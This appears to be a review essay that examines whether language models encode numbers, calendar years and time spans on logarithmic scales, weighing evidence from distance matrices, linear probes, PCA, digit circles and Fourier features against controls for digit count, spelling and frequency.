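# Do Language Models Represent Numbers, Dates and Durations on Logarithmic Scales?

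## What a logarithmic scale is and how to look for one in a network

Large language models learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Text is full of prices, distances, dates and waiting times, and a model that predicts it well has to represent these quantities internally. Since 2025, several groups have looked inside models to find out how. Some report a compressed scale, on which small or near quantities are spaced far apart and large or remote ones close together. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) describes such a scale for numbers, *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) for calendar years, and *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) for spans of time from a day to five centuries. Psychologists have long described human perception in a similar way. Other groups find evenly spaced values, separate codes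 for each digit, or wave-like patterns. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) reviews the disagreement and attributes it to differences in method.

The question matters partly because people who ask a model for a forecast or a plan rely on it to weigh near and distant consequences sensibly. Gupta and Shenk point out that a model that misjudges the time scale of a task may give too much weight to immediate reward, or put off action needed now. If a model's choices followed a logarithmic scale of time, delaying a harm from year 50 to year 100 would count for as much as delaying it from year 1 to year 2. Li and colleagues worry more broadly that models may organise the world in ways people cannot intuitively predict. But neither study measured a forecast or a plan, and a compressed internal scale would distort a forecast only through several steps, any of which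 may fail.

### Linear, power-law and logarithmic scales

A scale is a rule that gives each quantity x a position f(x). The candidates in this literature are:

- linear: f(x) = a·x + b
- power law: f(x) = a·x^β + b, with an exponent β above 0
- logarithmic: f(x) = a·log x + b

The constants a and b only stretch and shift the scale, and the base of the logarithm does not matter either. On a linear scale, equal differences cover equal distances, while on a logarithmic scale equal ratios do, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. A power law with an exponent between 0 and 1 falls between the two. The table shows where 10 and 100 lie on each scale, as a percentage of the distance from 1 to 1,000.

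| Quantity | Linear | Power law, β = 0.5 | Power law, β = 0.1 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 7.1 | 26.0 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 29.4 | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

As the exponent β shrinks toward 0, the power law approaches a logarithm. At β = 0.01, the number 10 falls at 32.6 and 100 at 65.9, which no realistic experiment could distinguish from a true logarithm. An exponent of 1 gives the linear scale, so the exponent is a convenient single measure of how strongly a scale is compressed.

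Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with two pairs of numbers, 10 and 20, and 500 and 510. The numbers in each pair differ by ten, but on a logarithmic scale the gap between 10 and 20 is 35 times as wide as the gap between 500 and 510.

### Weber, Fechner and Stevens

Ernst Heinrich Weber, a nineteenth-century German physiologist, found that the smallest difference in weight people can notice grows with the weight. Someone who can just tell 105 grams from 100 needs 210 grams to notice a difference from 200. The general form is Weber's law, ΔS / S = k, where S is the quantity, ΔS is the smallest noticeable change, and k is a constant called the Weber fraction (0.05 in this example). The law tends to break down for very faint stimuli. It describes only which differences people can detect and doesn't specify how heavy anything feels.

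Gustav Fechner, who published the law in 1860, went further by assuming that every just-noticeable step feels equally large. With a Weber fraction of 0.05, each step multiplies the weight by 1.05, so doubling it takes about 14 steps, whether from 100 to 200 grams or from 200 to 400. Felt weight then grows as the logarithm of actual weight. *Fechnerian Scaling* (2021) notes that the logarithm depends on both Weber's law, which is an empirical finding, and the equality of steps, which is a postulate. Luce and Edwards objected in 1958 that Fechner's way of adding up the steps is valid only where the Weber fraction is constant, as *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world* (2016) mentions. A logarithm is also undefined at zero. *Psychophysical laws as reflection of mental space properties* (2018) describes the usual fix, which is to add a small constant that represents sensory noise.

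In the 1950s, the American psychologist S. S. Stevens used people's direct ratings of how strong a stimulus seemed to propose a power law instead: perceived size = k·S^β, where the exponent β differs for each sense. Cacioli cites exponents from about 0.33 for brightness to 3.5 for electric shock. An exponent above 1 stretches large values apart, so Stevens's law does not always mean compression.

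For decades the two laws looked incompatible. Zhou, Duong and Simoncelli (2024), in *A unified framework for perceived magnitude and discriminability of sensory stimuli*, argue that ratings and detection thresholds come from different aspects of one representation. As the Simons Foundation's *Two Neuroscience Laws Governing How We Sense the World Finally United* (2024) explains, a person notices a change only when the internal change is larger than the internal noise. The threshold at x is therefore roughly the noise at x divided by the steepness of the scale at x. A logarithmic scale has steepness 1/x, so with constant noise the threshold grows in proportion to x, as Weber's law requires. But a linear scale gives the same thresholds if its noise grows in proportion to x. Thresholds alone therefore do not reveal the scale, in people or in language models.

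### What researchers measure inside a model

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or digits. Models differ in how they split numbers. Cacioli used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Meta's Llama-3-8B keeps 25 of them as single tokens, while Mistral AI's Mistral-7B splits all 26 into more than one token each.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, and after the last layer the model predicts the next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 entries, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. To find the point for 40, Cacioli placed 40 in five bland sentences such as "The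 number 40 is a quantity", recorded the activation at the number's last token, and averaged the five activations. Repeating this for every number gives a cloud of points at each layer, which researchers examine in three main ways.

Distance-matrix comparison measures the distance between the activations for each pair of numbers, so 26 numbers give 325 distances. A linear scale predicts distances that follow |x − y|, a logarithmic scale |log x − log y|, and a power law |x^β − y^β|. The researcher checks which prediction fits best, often with a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs from nearest to farthest. Because the 325 distances come from only 26 points, they are not independent, so Cacioli tested significance by shuffling the numbers 10,000 times. The method is good at distinguishing compressed from linear spacing but bad at distinguishing one kind of compression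 from another, and Cacioli concedes that any smooth compression would give similar rank correlations.

A probe is a simple formula that tries to read a property off the activation. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results; training consists of finding weights that bring the sums close to the true values. The researcher chooses what to predict. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), the target is the base-2 logarithm of the number, and training minimises

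‖log₂ x − Hw − b‖² + λ‖w‖²

where x holds the true numbers, H the activations, w the weights and b a constant, and the last term discourages large weights. A probe can succeed for empty reasons. Cacioli's had 4,096 weights and 26 numbers to fit, and it fitted perfectly at every layer, as it would have with almost any 26 targets. Only success on numbers left out of training counts for much.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the cloud of points spreads most, then the direction of next greatest spread, and so on, without using a target as a probe does. The researcher then looks at how the numbers fall along the leading directions. PCA and a probe can give different answers for the same model. AlQuabeh and colleagues analysed the same models with PCA and with partial least squares, a relative of the linear probe that uses the numbers' values to pick its direction.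 Their index of spacing equals 1 for a logarithmic scale and 10 for a linear one. For Llama-2-7B it was 0.83 with PCA and 2.62 with partial least squares. They attribute the difference to the target, because fitting a direction to it pulls the points towards the target's spacing. That seems right, but PCA can also mislead, because the direction of greatest spread need not reflect the numbers' size, and it held only 31 to 60 per cent of the spread in the six models they tested.

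### Three meanings of "logarithmic"

A claim that a model represents numbers logarithmically may mean that distances between activations are compressed, that a probe can read out the logarithm of the value, or that the model's behaviour depends on ratios, so that telling 10 from 20 is about as hard as telling 500 from 1,000. Papers often switch between these meanings, although none implies the others.

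Logarithmic spacing alone does not show how well a network can distinguish or compare numbers. A network that stores only log₁₀ x holds 500 as 2.699 and 510 as 2.708, a gap of 0.009, compared with 0.301 between 10 and 20. Without noise, raising 10 to the stored power still recovers each number exactly. Errors appear only once noise is comparable to the gaps. In a real model, noise could come from rounding, from the other information an activation holds, or from later layers that read the value imprecisely, and whether there is enough of it to matter has to be measured. Cacioli found similar logarithmic spacing in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, then asked each model which of two plainly written numbers was larger. Llama was right 99.9 per cent of the time, while Mistral was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, because it chose by the position of the answer and ignored the numbers.

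Ratio-dependent behaviour also does not show that the distances are compressed, since a linear scale whose noise grows with the quantity produces it too. This ambiguity has come up repeatedly in animal research. *Sources of noise during accumulation of evidence*, a study of rats, describes both mechanisms and reports that its data could not distinguish between them. *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* adds that in people the two can be distinguished by considering response times along with accuracy. A language model does the same amount of computation for every token, so it has no obvious equivalent of a response time, at least when it answers without writing out its reasoning first.

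A linear probe can recover a number's logarithm even when the activations are not spaced logarithmically. Suppose the activations have just two entries, x and log₁₀ x. A linear probe recovers the logarithm perfectly by ignoring the first entry, but the distances between activations depend almost entirely on x, so a distance-matrix comparison would show a linear scale. Activations can also be spaced logarithmically on the tested numbers without encoding each number's logarithm. Suppose a network keeps only the number of digits and places one-, two-, three- and four-digit numbers at equal steps along a line. Its distances between 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are perfectly logarithmic, but no probe could tell 200 from 900.

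A probe may also read information that the model doesn't use. Gupta and Shenk studied the attention heads, which move information between tokens, in seven models. They ranked the heads by how well a probe could read the time horizon from each, and again by how much altering each one changed the output. Almost no heads were in the top ten of both rankings.

### Why the range and choice of values matter

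Over a short range, a logarithm is nearly a straight line. For the whole numbers from 70 to 130, the correlation between x and log x is 0.997, so data that fit one will fit the other. From 1 to 1,000 it falls to 0.87, and the two become easy to tell apart. AlQuabeh and colleagues suggest that narrow ranges partly explain earlier reports of linear codes. The calendar years that Li and colleagues tested, 1525 to 2524, span a factor of only 1.66, so the logarithm of the year is nearly a linear function of the year. Their evidence for compression is based instead on distance from a reference year near the present.

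Narrow ranges cause a second difficulty, because the differences in size become so small that other properties of the numbers can outweigh them. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) makes the same comparison for 4 to 20 and for 70 to 130. Across five instruction-tuned models, the best rank correlation with logarithmic distance ran from 0.60 to 0.92 on the lower range and from 0.14 to 0.44 on the upper one. Adding an extra gap between 99 and 100, where two digits become three, improved the upper fit considerably, from 0.44 to 0.68 for Llama. The reported strength of a logarithmic fit therefore depends partly on which numbers are tested.

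Widely spaced values bring the opposite risk. If a researcher tests only 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the logarithms are evenly spaced, so a model that merely keeps the items in order at equal distances will look logarithmic. Gupta and Shenk used ten horizons, from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years", most of them several times longer than the one before. The logarithms of those horizons in days have a correlation of 0.995 with the ranks 1 to 10. When Gupta and Shenk compared the two accounts, the logarithm fit better in all seven models, but only by 2.6 to 4.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of fit. By their own rule, a difference of up to 6 is inconclusive, so their results don't adequately support their conclusion that the models encode the magnitude of elapsed time and not just its order.

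AlQuabeh and colleagues tested numbers from 1 to 20 and in narrow bands around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten, with nothing between 120 and 981. A model that encoded only the number of digits could also pass that test. To try to rule this out, they repeated it with random letter strings of matching length, which fell less neatly along a line. In Llama-2-7B, the leading direction accounted for 24 per cent of the spread for letters and 60 per cent for numbers. Length alone is therefore an unlikely explanation in that model, but the experiment doesn't show how the model spaces 200, 500 and 900.

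A better design covers several powers of ten, includes values between them, and compares a logarithmic fit with rank order, digit count and a straight line. A wide range still has a drawback. *Measuring quantities using oscillators and pulse generators*, which deals with timing in people and animals, warns that different magnitudes may engage different neural mechanisms. Language models may have a similar problem, since a tokeniser can treat three-digit and six-digit numbers differently, and a single smooth curve fitted to both may combine two separate encodings.

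## Distances between numbers inside models

The first comparisons of distances between numbers inside models drew on human response times. People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together (the distance effect), when both are large (the size effect) and when their ratio is near 1 (the ratio effect). *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (Shah, Marupudi and colleagues, 2023) tested language models for the same effects. The researchers had no response times to measure, so they assumed that the more similar a model's representations of two numbers are, the longer a person would take to compare the numbers. On that assumption, all three effects appeared. Only the size effect points to compression, because evenly spaced numbers also produce a distance effect and, over a short range, much of the ratio effect. Later studies measure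 the spacing directly.

### Steps between powers of ten

AlQuabeh and colleagues gave six models prompts that repeat three random numbers and then leave a fourth unfinished, for example "7=7, 103=103, 12=12, 998=". They recorded the activation at the last equals sign, where the model is about to repeat the number, and kept only the numbers that the model repeated correctly. The numbers came from ranges around powers of ten: 1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1,020 and so on.

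They then ran PCA at every layer and chose the layer where the leading direction explained the largest share of the variance. They used a rank correlation to measure how well positions along that direction followed the true order of the numbers, with 1 for perfect order. To measure the spacing, they averaged the positions in each band and fitted a scaling index, the factor by which the step from one band to the next grows. The index is 1 on a logarithmic scale and 10 on a linear one. If it is below 1, the steps shrink, which is stronger compression than a logarithm gives.

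The table gives both measures for numbers and for a control with random strings of letters.

| Model | Order: numbers | Order: letters | Scaling index: numbers | Scaling index: letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 0.16 |
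| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 0.47 |

For numbers, the index ranges from 0.54 to 1.33, far closer to 1 than to 10. The base-10 logarithm of the index is the equivalent power-law exponent, which ranges from −0.27 to 0.12. A scale with a negative exponent levels off towards a ceiling. If these values are taken at face value, all six models compress numbers heavily, and three compress them more than a logarithm would.

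Llama-3.1-8B should not count towards that total. Its leading direction hardly puts the numbers in order (rank correlation 0.41), so the length of the steps along it means little. The model does represent the order, since partial least squares, which uses the numbers' values to choose its direction, reached 0.93 at a different layer. But the activations at the layer the selection rule picked vary mostly by something other than order.

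Other work suggests that this is common. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study of standard number-token embeddings, the lists of numbers a model starts from before its first layer. In that study, PCA did not put successive integers in order. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues reconstructed numbers almost perfectly from the embeddings of several providers' models, yet the principal components explained less than 40 per cent of the variance.

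The index does seem to measure a real property of the models. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues estimated a similar scaling factor for nine base models and found that those with less compression compared numbers more accurately. But the sample is small, and the models differ in many ways besides their number lines.

### How far string length explains the result

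AlQuabeh and colleagues used strings of random letters to check whether length alone could put the numbers in order. They put the strings in the same kind of prompt and treated each one as a base-26 number with arbitrary letter values, so almost all the "order" among them comes from their length.

In Pythia, the letters score 0.89 for order and 0.53 for spacing, so close to the numbers' 0.94 and 0.54 that the scores barely distinguish the two. Mistral's letters also score 0.89 for order, but their spacing differs from that of its numbers. The control works much better in Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 Large, where the letters score only 0.45 and 0.11.

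The high rank correlations for numbers are also weaker evidence than they look. A hypothetical model that represented only the number of digits, and ordered numbers of equal length at random, would score about 0.94 if the test numbers were split evenly among four lengths and 0.96 if they were split among five. Five of the six models score between 0.93 and 0.97. The hypothetical model would also get an index near 1, because the average number of digits rises in almost equal steps, from 1.55 in the band from 1 to 20 to 2.53 in the band from 81 to 120 and 3.53 in the band from 981 to 1,020.

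The problem is more widespread with partial least squares. Letter strings scored between 0.81 and 0.93 for order in all six models, and the index was between 0.88 and 0.97 in five of them. Because the method searches for such a direction, finding one is weaker evidence than finding it with PCA. Still, every model seems to have a direction that orders strings by length at nearly equal steps, and the number line could lie along that same direction.

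The numbers did stand out from the letters in one way, as their leading direction held 1.5 to 2.5 times as much of the spread. But some difference was likely anyway, because strings drawn from 26 letters vary in more ways than strings drawn from ten digits, and in five of the six models the two figures come from different layers. I don't think the evidence is equally strong for all six models. Length could account for the whole result in Pythia, but probably does not in Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 Large.

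### Twenty-six numbers from 1 to 1,000

Cacioli tested 26 values, including some between powers of ten: the whole numbers from 1 to 10, 15, the tens from 20 to 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Before collecting any data, Cacioli publicly registered the hypotheses and the pass mark. To pass at a given layer, the logarithmic scale had to beat the linear one on both rank correlation and the Akaike criterion. It did so at all 16 upper layers of Llama-3-8B and of Mistral-7B, whether Cacioli measured distance by the angle between two activations or by the straight line between them.

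At Llama's best layers, the logarithmic scale explained 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distances between numbers, while the linear scale explained 14 to 32 per cent. The rank correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic scale and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear scale. Distances in the base version of Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions, fit the logarithmic scale at least as well, so the spacing comes from learning to predict text.

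When Cacioli let the exponent of a power law vary, the best fit was near 0.01, which makes the curve practically logarithmic. Cacioli interprets this as stronger compression than in any human sense. That comparison means little, because Stevens's exponents for human senses come from ratings of felt intensity, while this one comes from distances between activations. The value is also slightly suspicious because it was the same to two decimals for three models, which may mean that the fitting routine had reached the lowest exponent it allowed. If so, the best exponent could be zero or negative, as the indices below 1 in AlQuabeh and colleagues' table imply.

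Several controls bear on length and frequency:

- **Digit count.** Cacioli split the variation in distance between the logarithm and the number of digits. The logarithm accounted for 55 to 63 per cent and digit count for 8 to 15 per cent. A model that held only length could not produce this result.
- **Tokens.** A control for single-token numbers changed the fit by only 0.006. But 25 of the 26 numbers were single tokens in Llama already, so it could hardly have changed much. The agreement between Llama and Mistral, which splits every number, is better evidence.
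- **Frequency.** Small numbers are common in text, so Cacioli matched the 26 numbers with 26 nouns of similar probability. Distances between the nouns followed their meanings (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.66) and barely followed their frequency (0.04 to 0.17).

The results for nouns show that models do not generally arrange words by frequency, but they don't rule out an effect of frequency on numbers, because larger numbers are nearly always rarer. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), which also used 26 numbers, found that how much a number's representation varied had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the number's frequency in text. Frequency is therefore strongly related to at least this aspect of how models represent numbers.

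Cacioli later added a third model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, outside the registered plan. The logarithmic scale again fitted best at every upper layer, but apart from the final layer it explained at most 54 per cent of the variation in distances between numbers. Cacioli suggests that this may be because Qwen's activations are shorter, with 3,584 entries instead of 4,096, but a difference of an eighth seems too small to explain it.

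### Equal steps would look logarithmic too

A larger problem is that the 26 numbers chosen are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Half of them are 30 or below, and the gaps widen towards 1,000. The correlation between a number's logarithm and its position in the list, from 1 to 26, is 0.993.

If a model put these numbers in order at equal steps, a logarithmic scale would explain 96 per cent of the variation in distance across the 325 pairs, and a linear scale would explain 24 per cent. The linear figure is in the middle of the range Cacioli observed in Llama. Equal steps would therefore also produce the main evidence for a logarithmic scale, which is the contrast between a good logarithmic fit and a poor linear one. Cacioli compared linear, power-law and logarithmic scales but did not include equal steps.

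A model has no information about which 26 numbers a researcher will pick, but it could still space them in nearly equal steps by representing each number's length and first digit. Going from 1 to 2, from 20 to 30 or from 200 to 300 would then each be one step. The digit-count control doesn't rule this out, because it leaves out the first digit.

The existing data could distinguish the two accounts because the set includes 10, 20, 80 and 90. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 10 and 20 is almost six times as wide as the gap between 80 and 90. If models instead represent a number by its digit count and first digit, the two gaps are equal.

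Even if a scale passed that test, distances couldn't show whether the numbers lie along one line or along a curve that bends through many dimensions, because each distance reduces thousands of entries to a single figure. Length, first digit and frequency could each affect the distances, and their combined effect could resemble a logarithm even if the model doesn't store one. The model may also use wave-like codes. Cacioli planned to search for them only if the three scales fitted badly, and didn't search because none fitted badly enough.

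### Gaps where a digit is added

In the study that compared the ranges around 10 and 100, Cacioli also measured the distance between neighbouring numbers where the second has an extra digit. In six models, the distance from 9 to 10 was 1.42 to 2.29 times the average distance between neighbouring numbers from 4 to 20. On an exact logarithmic scale, it would be 1.05 times the average. The models showed no such jump at 15.

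Cacioli added an extra distance at 10 and at 100. This raised the average rank correlation by 0.02 to 0.09 at 10 and by 0.16 to 0.48 at 100. A false boundary at 150 raised it by only 0.01 to 0.04.

The tokeniser doesn't explain the gaps. Most of these models use an extra token for each extra digit, but Llama stores 9, 10, 99 and 100 as one token each and has the gaps too. Order alone doesn't explain them either. When Cacioli taught the models an order for invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket", the extra distance improved the fit by less than 0.02. The remaining possible explanations are the written form of the numbers and the different ways texts use one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

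In studies that cover several powers of ten, these gaps push any fit towards a logarithm, because they add an equal step each time the number grows tenfold, at 10, 100 and 1,000. Without the gaps, the scale may be less logarithmic.

### Similarity ratings and spelling

Length is only one feature of a written number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested spelling more fully, using the models' answers without examining their internals. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pair was rated in both orders, which gave a million ratings per model.

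They compared the ratings with two distances. One is the Levenshtein or edit distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace in order to turn one string into the other. It is 1 for 100 and 200. The other, which they call log-linear, is

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

with a tiny constant added to each number so that zero has a logarithm. Apart from that constant, the exponential equals the smaller number divided by the larger. The predicted similarity of 10 and 20 is therefore 0.5, and that of 500 and 510 is 0.98.

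On average, the log-linear distance alone explained 61 per cent of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone explained 21 per cent, and both together explained 73 per cent. When a plain linear distance replaced the log-linear one, the combined figure was 57 per cent. This suggests that the ratings depend more on ratios than on differences, but the comparison was uneven because only the log-linear distance levels off for numbers that are far apart. A linear distance that also levelled off would have made the comparison fairer.

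The blend varied with the model and the wording. For Llama-3.1-70B, the log-linear distance explained 78 per cent and edit distance 11 per cent. For GPT-4o, the figures were 43 and 36 per cent. Marjieh and colleagues then used programming type labels to mark the numbers as integers or strings. The string label raised the average share for edit distance to 31 per cent, and the integer label lowered it to 16 per cent. Writing the numbers in base 4 had a stronger effect, making Llama-3.1-70B's ratings follow spelling slightly more closely than size.

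A model's similarity ratings are less direct evidence of its internal spacing than distances measured in its activations. The model could learn from text that people call 500 and 510 similar and 10 and 20 different, and repeat that judgment however it spaces the numbers internally. Marjieh and colleagues therefore trained two linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one to predict the log-linear distance between the two numbers in the prompt and one to predict their edit distance. The first probe's output had a correlation of 0.92 with log-linear distance. The second probe's output had a correlation of 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with log-linear distance, although the two distances have a correlation of only 0.27 with each other. Size and spelling thus seem to overlap inside the model as well. The probes don't help to choose between a logarithmic and a linear scale, because neither was trained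 to predict linear distance.

Spelling can also affect decisions. In one scenario, a model had to choose which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube, the one spelled more like the target, in 37 per cent of three-digit problems and 47 per cent of five-digit ones. GPT-4o did so in 0.02 and 0.41 per cent. 791 is closer on both a linear and a logarithmic scale, so these errors are due to spelling and are not evidence about compression. Both models date from 2024 and answered without reasoning first.

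### The same numbers in words and in different tasks

The numbers from 1 to 9 avoid the problem of length, since each is a single digit. As English words they have three to five letters, and their length doesn't follow their numerical size. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) used both forms in *The Representational Geometry of Number*. They placed the nine numbers in sentences about quantities, comparisons, sums, products, counting order, odd and even numbers, and primes, and recorded activations from BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics.

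Digits and number words occupied separate regions in these models, but the numbers were arranged similarly in each. Cacioli registered a test with number words but did not run it, so this similarity is the best available evidence that the arrangement does not depend on digits. But the evidence covers a short range of numbers, over which the correlation between a number and its logarithm is 0.95.

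Hu and colleagues also compared the arrangement across tasks. They rotated, shifted and resized one task's set of points to match another's as closely as possible, then measured the remaining mismatch. It averaged about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers. But the points for different tasks mostly lay along different directions in the activations. The main directions for one task usually captured less than a fifth of the spread in another. In the mathematical model, the direction that separates odd from even numbers was almost at right angles to the direction for size.

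A single leading direction, measured with one kind of prompt, may therefore miss much of how a model arranges numbers. The degree of compression can also change with the prompt. The distance and ratio effects were strong in nearly every task, but the size effect, which indicates compression, was less stable. BERT showed the size effect throughout. The mathematical model showed it in sentences about a greater number or the next number, but not in the matching sentences about a smaller number or the previous number.

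## Reading a number's value out of a model

Probes test what can be recovered about a number from a single activation, whereas distances between activations show how far apart a model places two numbers. Probing results so far seem to conflict. Researchers have variously reported that models encode a number's value linearly, encode its logarithm, encode each digit separately, or encode the number as a set of waves. Part of the conflict arises because the groups trained their probes to predict different things.

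### Probes for overall size

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B 1,000 addition problems for each number length from 2 to 10 digits. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict log₂ x for each number x in the problem. They used the logarithm because the values covered so wide a range that a regression on x itself could go wrong. "Linearly" in the title therefore refers to the probe and doesn't imply that the model spaces numbers evenly. A model that stored logarithms would give the same result.

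The predictions correlated very highly with the true logarithms at every layer, but that is easy to achieve over such a range. If the numbers of each length were spread evenly, a probe that read only the number of digits would explain 99 per cent of the variation in log₂ x. At layer 0 of Llama-2-7B, the predictions were nearly the same for all numbers of the same length, but by layer 10 they followed the true values closely. Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict a random number with as many digits as the real one. Those probes made larger errors, so the activations encode more than the number of digits.

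As a harder test, Zhu and colleagues counted how often a probe's reading came within 1 per cent of the true number. At every layer, fewer than half of the readings were that close. Readings were best in the middle layers and got worse in the late ones. A small neural network probe did not clearly outperform the linear one, which they take as evidence that the encoding is linear or nearly so. The result could equally mean that neither probe found the part of the activation that holds the exact value.

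Precision also fell as numbers got longer. These models read a number one digit at a time, so the researchers took 8-digit numbers and probed the value so far at each digit: 12, then 123, then 1,234. The share of readings within 1 per cent of the correct value dropped considerably as digits were added. AlQuabeh and colleagues see this as a sign of logarithmic encoding, which gives small numbers finer resolution. But a 1 per cent margin widens in proportion to the number, so on a logarithmic scale with constant noise, the share within it would stay the same. The drop may instead have occurred because only 90 two-digit values exist, and each would have appeared several times in the probe's training data.

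*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* applied the same kind of probe to seven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, again with log₂ x as the target. The numbers were written in two notations, as in 570 and 5.7 × 10². On synthetic questions, the probe's median error was 2.3 per cent at the best layer of Mistral-7B. On text from scientific papers it was 19 per cent, and the probe explained only about half the variation in the logarithm, so some estimates must have been much further off. The researchers suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different directions.

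They also concede that the 2.3 per cent figure depends on a narrow format. A probe trained on one notation explained only 34 to 56 per cent of the variation in the other, but a probe trained on both explained over 99.8 per cent.

Guessing the middle of the possible range from only a number's length and first digit would give a median error of about 4.5 per cent, if numbers were spread evenly within each length. Knowing the first two digits would reduce the error to about 0.5 per cent. An error of 2.3 per cent therefore requires partial information about the second digit.

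The probe's readings are too coarse to rank close numbers reliably. When the researchers compared its predictions for two numbers, accuracy declined once the numbers were within a factor of two of each other and fell to chance when they differed by less than about 15 per cent. This is worse than a median error of 2.3 per cent would suggest, so the errors may be larger on close pairs or in models other than Mistral. A separate classifier, trained on the activation at the end of the question to tell which number was larger, did much better in four of the seven models, even though the models themselves often answered wrongly. Those activations evidently hold finer information about the two numbers than the magnitude probe recovers.

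### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) looked for individual digits inside the model because of the errors models make in arithmetic. When Llama 3 8B got the sum of seven numbers wrong, it was usually off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the errors affected a single digit. If the model were adding noisy magnitudes, its wrong answers should instead cluster around the right one.

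They also asked the model to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was wrong on 6 per cent of pairs that differed in the units, 3 per cent of those that differed in the tens and 8 per cent of those that differed in the hundreds. If the model represented numbers on a linear or logarithmic scale, a difference in the hundreds should have been by far the easiest to notice.

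Their probes map an activation to a point on a circle. A digit t in base 10 has the target

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

so each digit is 36 degrees further round than the one before, and 9 is next to 0. The researcher reads the angle and rounds it to the nearest digit. With one circle for each decimal place, the probes recovered every digit of unseen numbers up to 2,000 in 91 per cent of cases for Llama and 92 per cent for Mistral, averaged over all but the first few layers. When Levy and Geva placed the whole number on a single circle with 2,000 positions, they recovered it less than 1 per cent of the time.

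That last comparison is uneven because positions on the large circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. A reading could be off by 1 per cent of the circle, close enough to give the number's rough size, and still count as a failure. Other number bases are a better control, since a circle with nine or eleven positions is about as easy to read as one with ten. In bases other than 10, accuracy typically stayed below 20 per cent, with base 5 a partial exception, so the models do seem to represent decimal digits in particular. The tokeniser can't be the whole reason, because Llama stores every number up to 999 as one token. The probes also worked on number words, recovering 69 per cent of the numbers from "zero" to "fifty" at the best layer.

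To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva turned one digit half-way round its circle, which should change 375 into 325, and asked Llama to add zero. The model gave the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and came close in about half. They conclude that the model uses the digits but may also represent numbers in other ways.

### Waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100

The reading from the units-digit circle repeats every ten numbers, so it can also be treated as a wave. Several groups have looked for such patterns by taking the activations for successive numbers and applying a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different periods. They keep finding periods of 2, 5 and 10.

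Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, worked out what the waves do in GPT-2 XL after training it further on sums. For 15 + 93, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers, another raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and most raised the scores of numbers near 108. Waves with long periods supplied the answer's rough size, and waves with short periods supplied its remainders after division by numbers such as 2 and 10. The sum of five waves was enough to single out 108. Between layers 20 and 30, the model's provisional answers were often within ten of the right one but rarely exact.

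Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined a straight line with the waves. In their account the activation for a number a is approximately

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each period T of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a matrix C that places the nine terms in the model's activations. With a single period, the numbers would wind upwards along a helix. To test the fit, they replaced GPT-J's activation for a number in a sum with the helix's approximation and measured how far the right answer's score recovered. The real activation raised the score by 8.3, the helix by 7.2, and the activation's nine leading principal components by 6.1. The circles without the straight line still managed 6.8, so the line contributes little to addition. In integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix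 did worse than the principal components, which suggests that it leaves something out.

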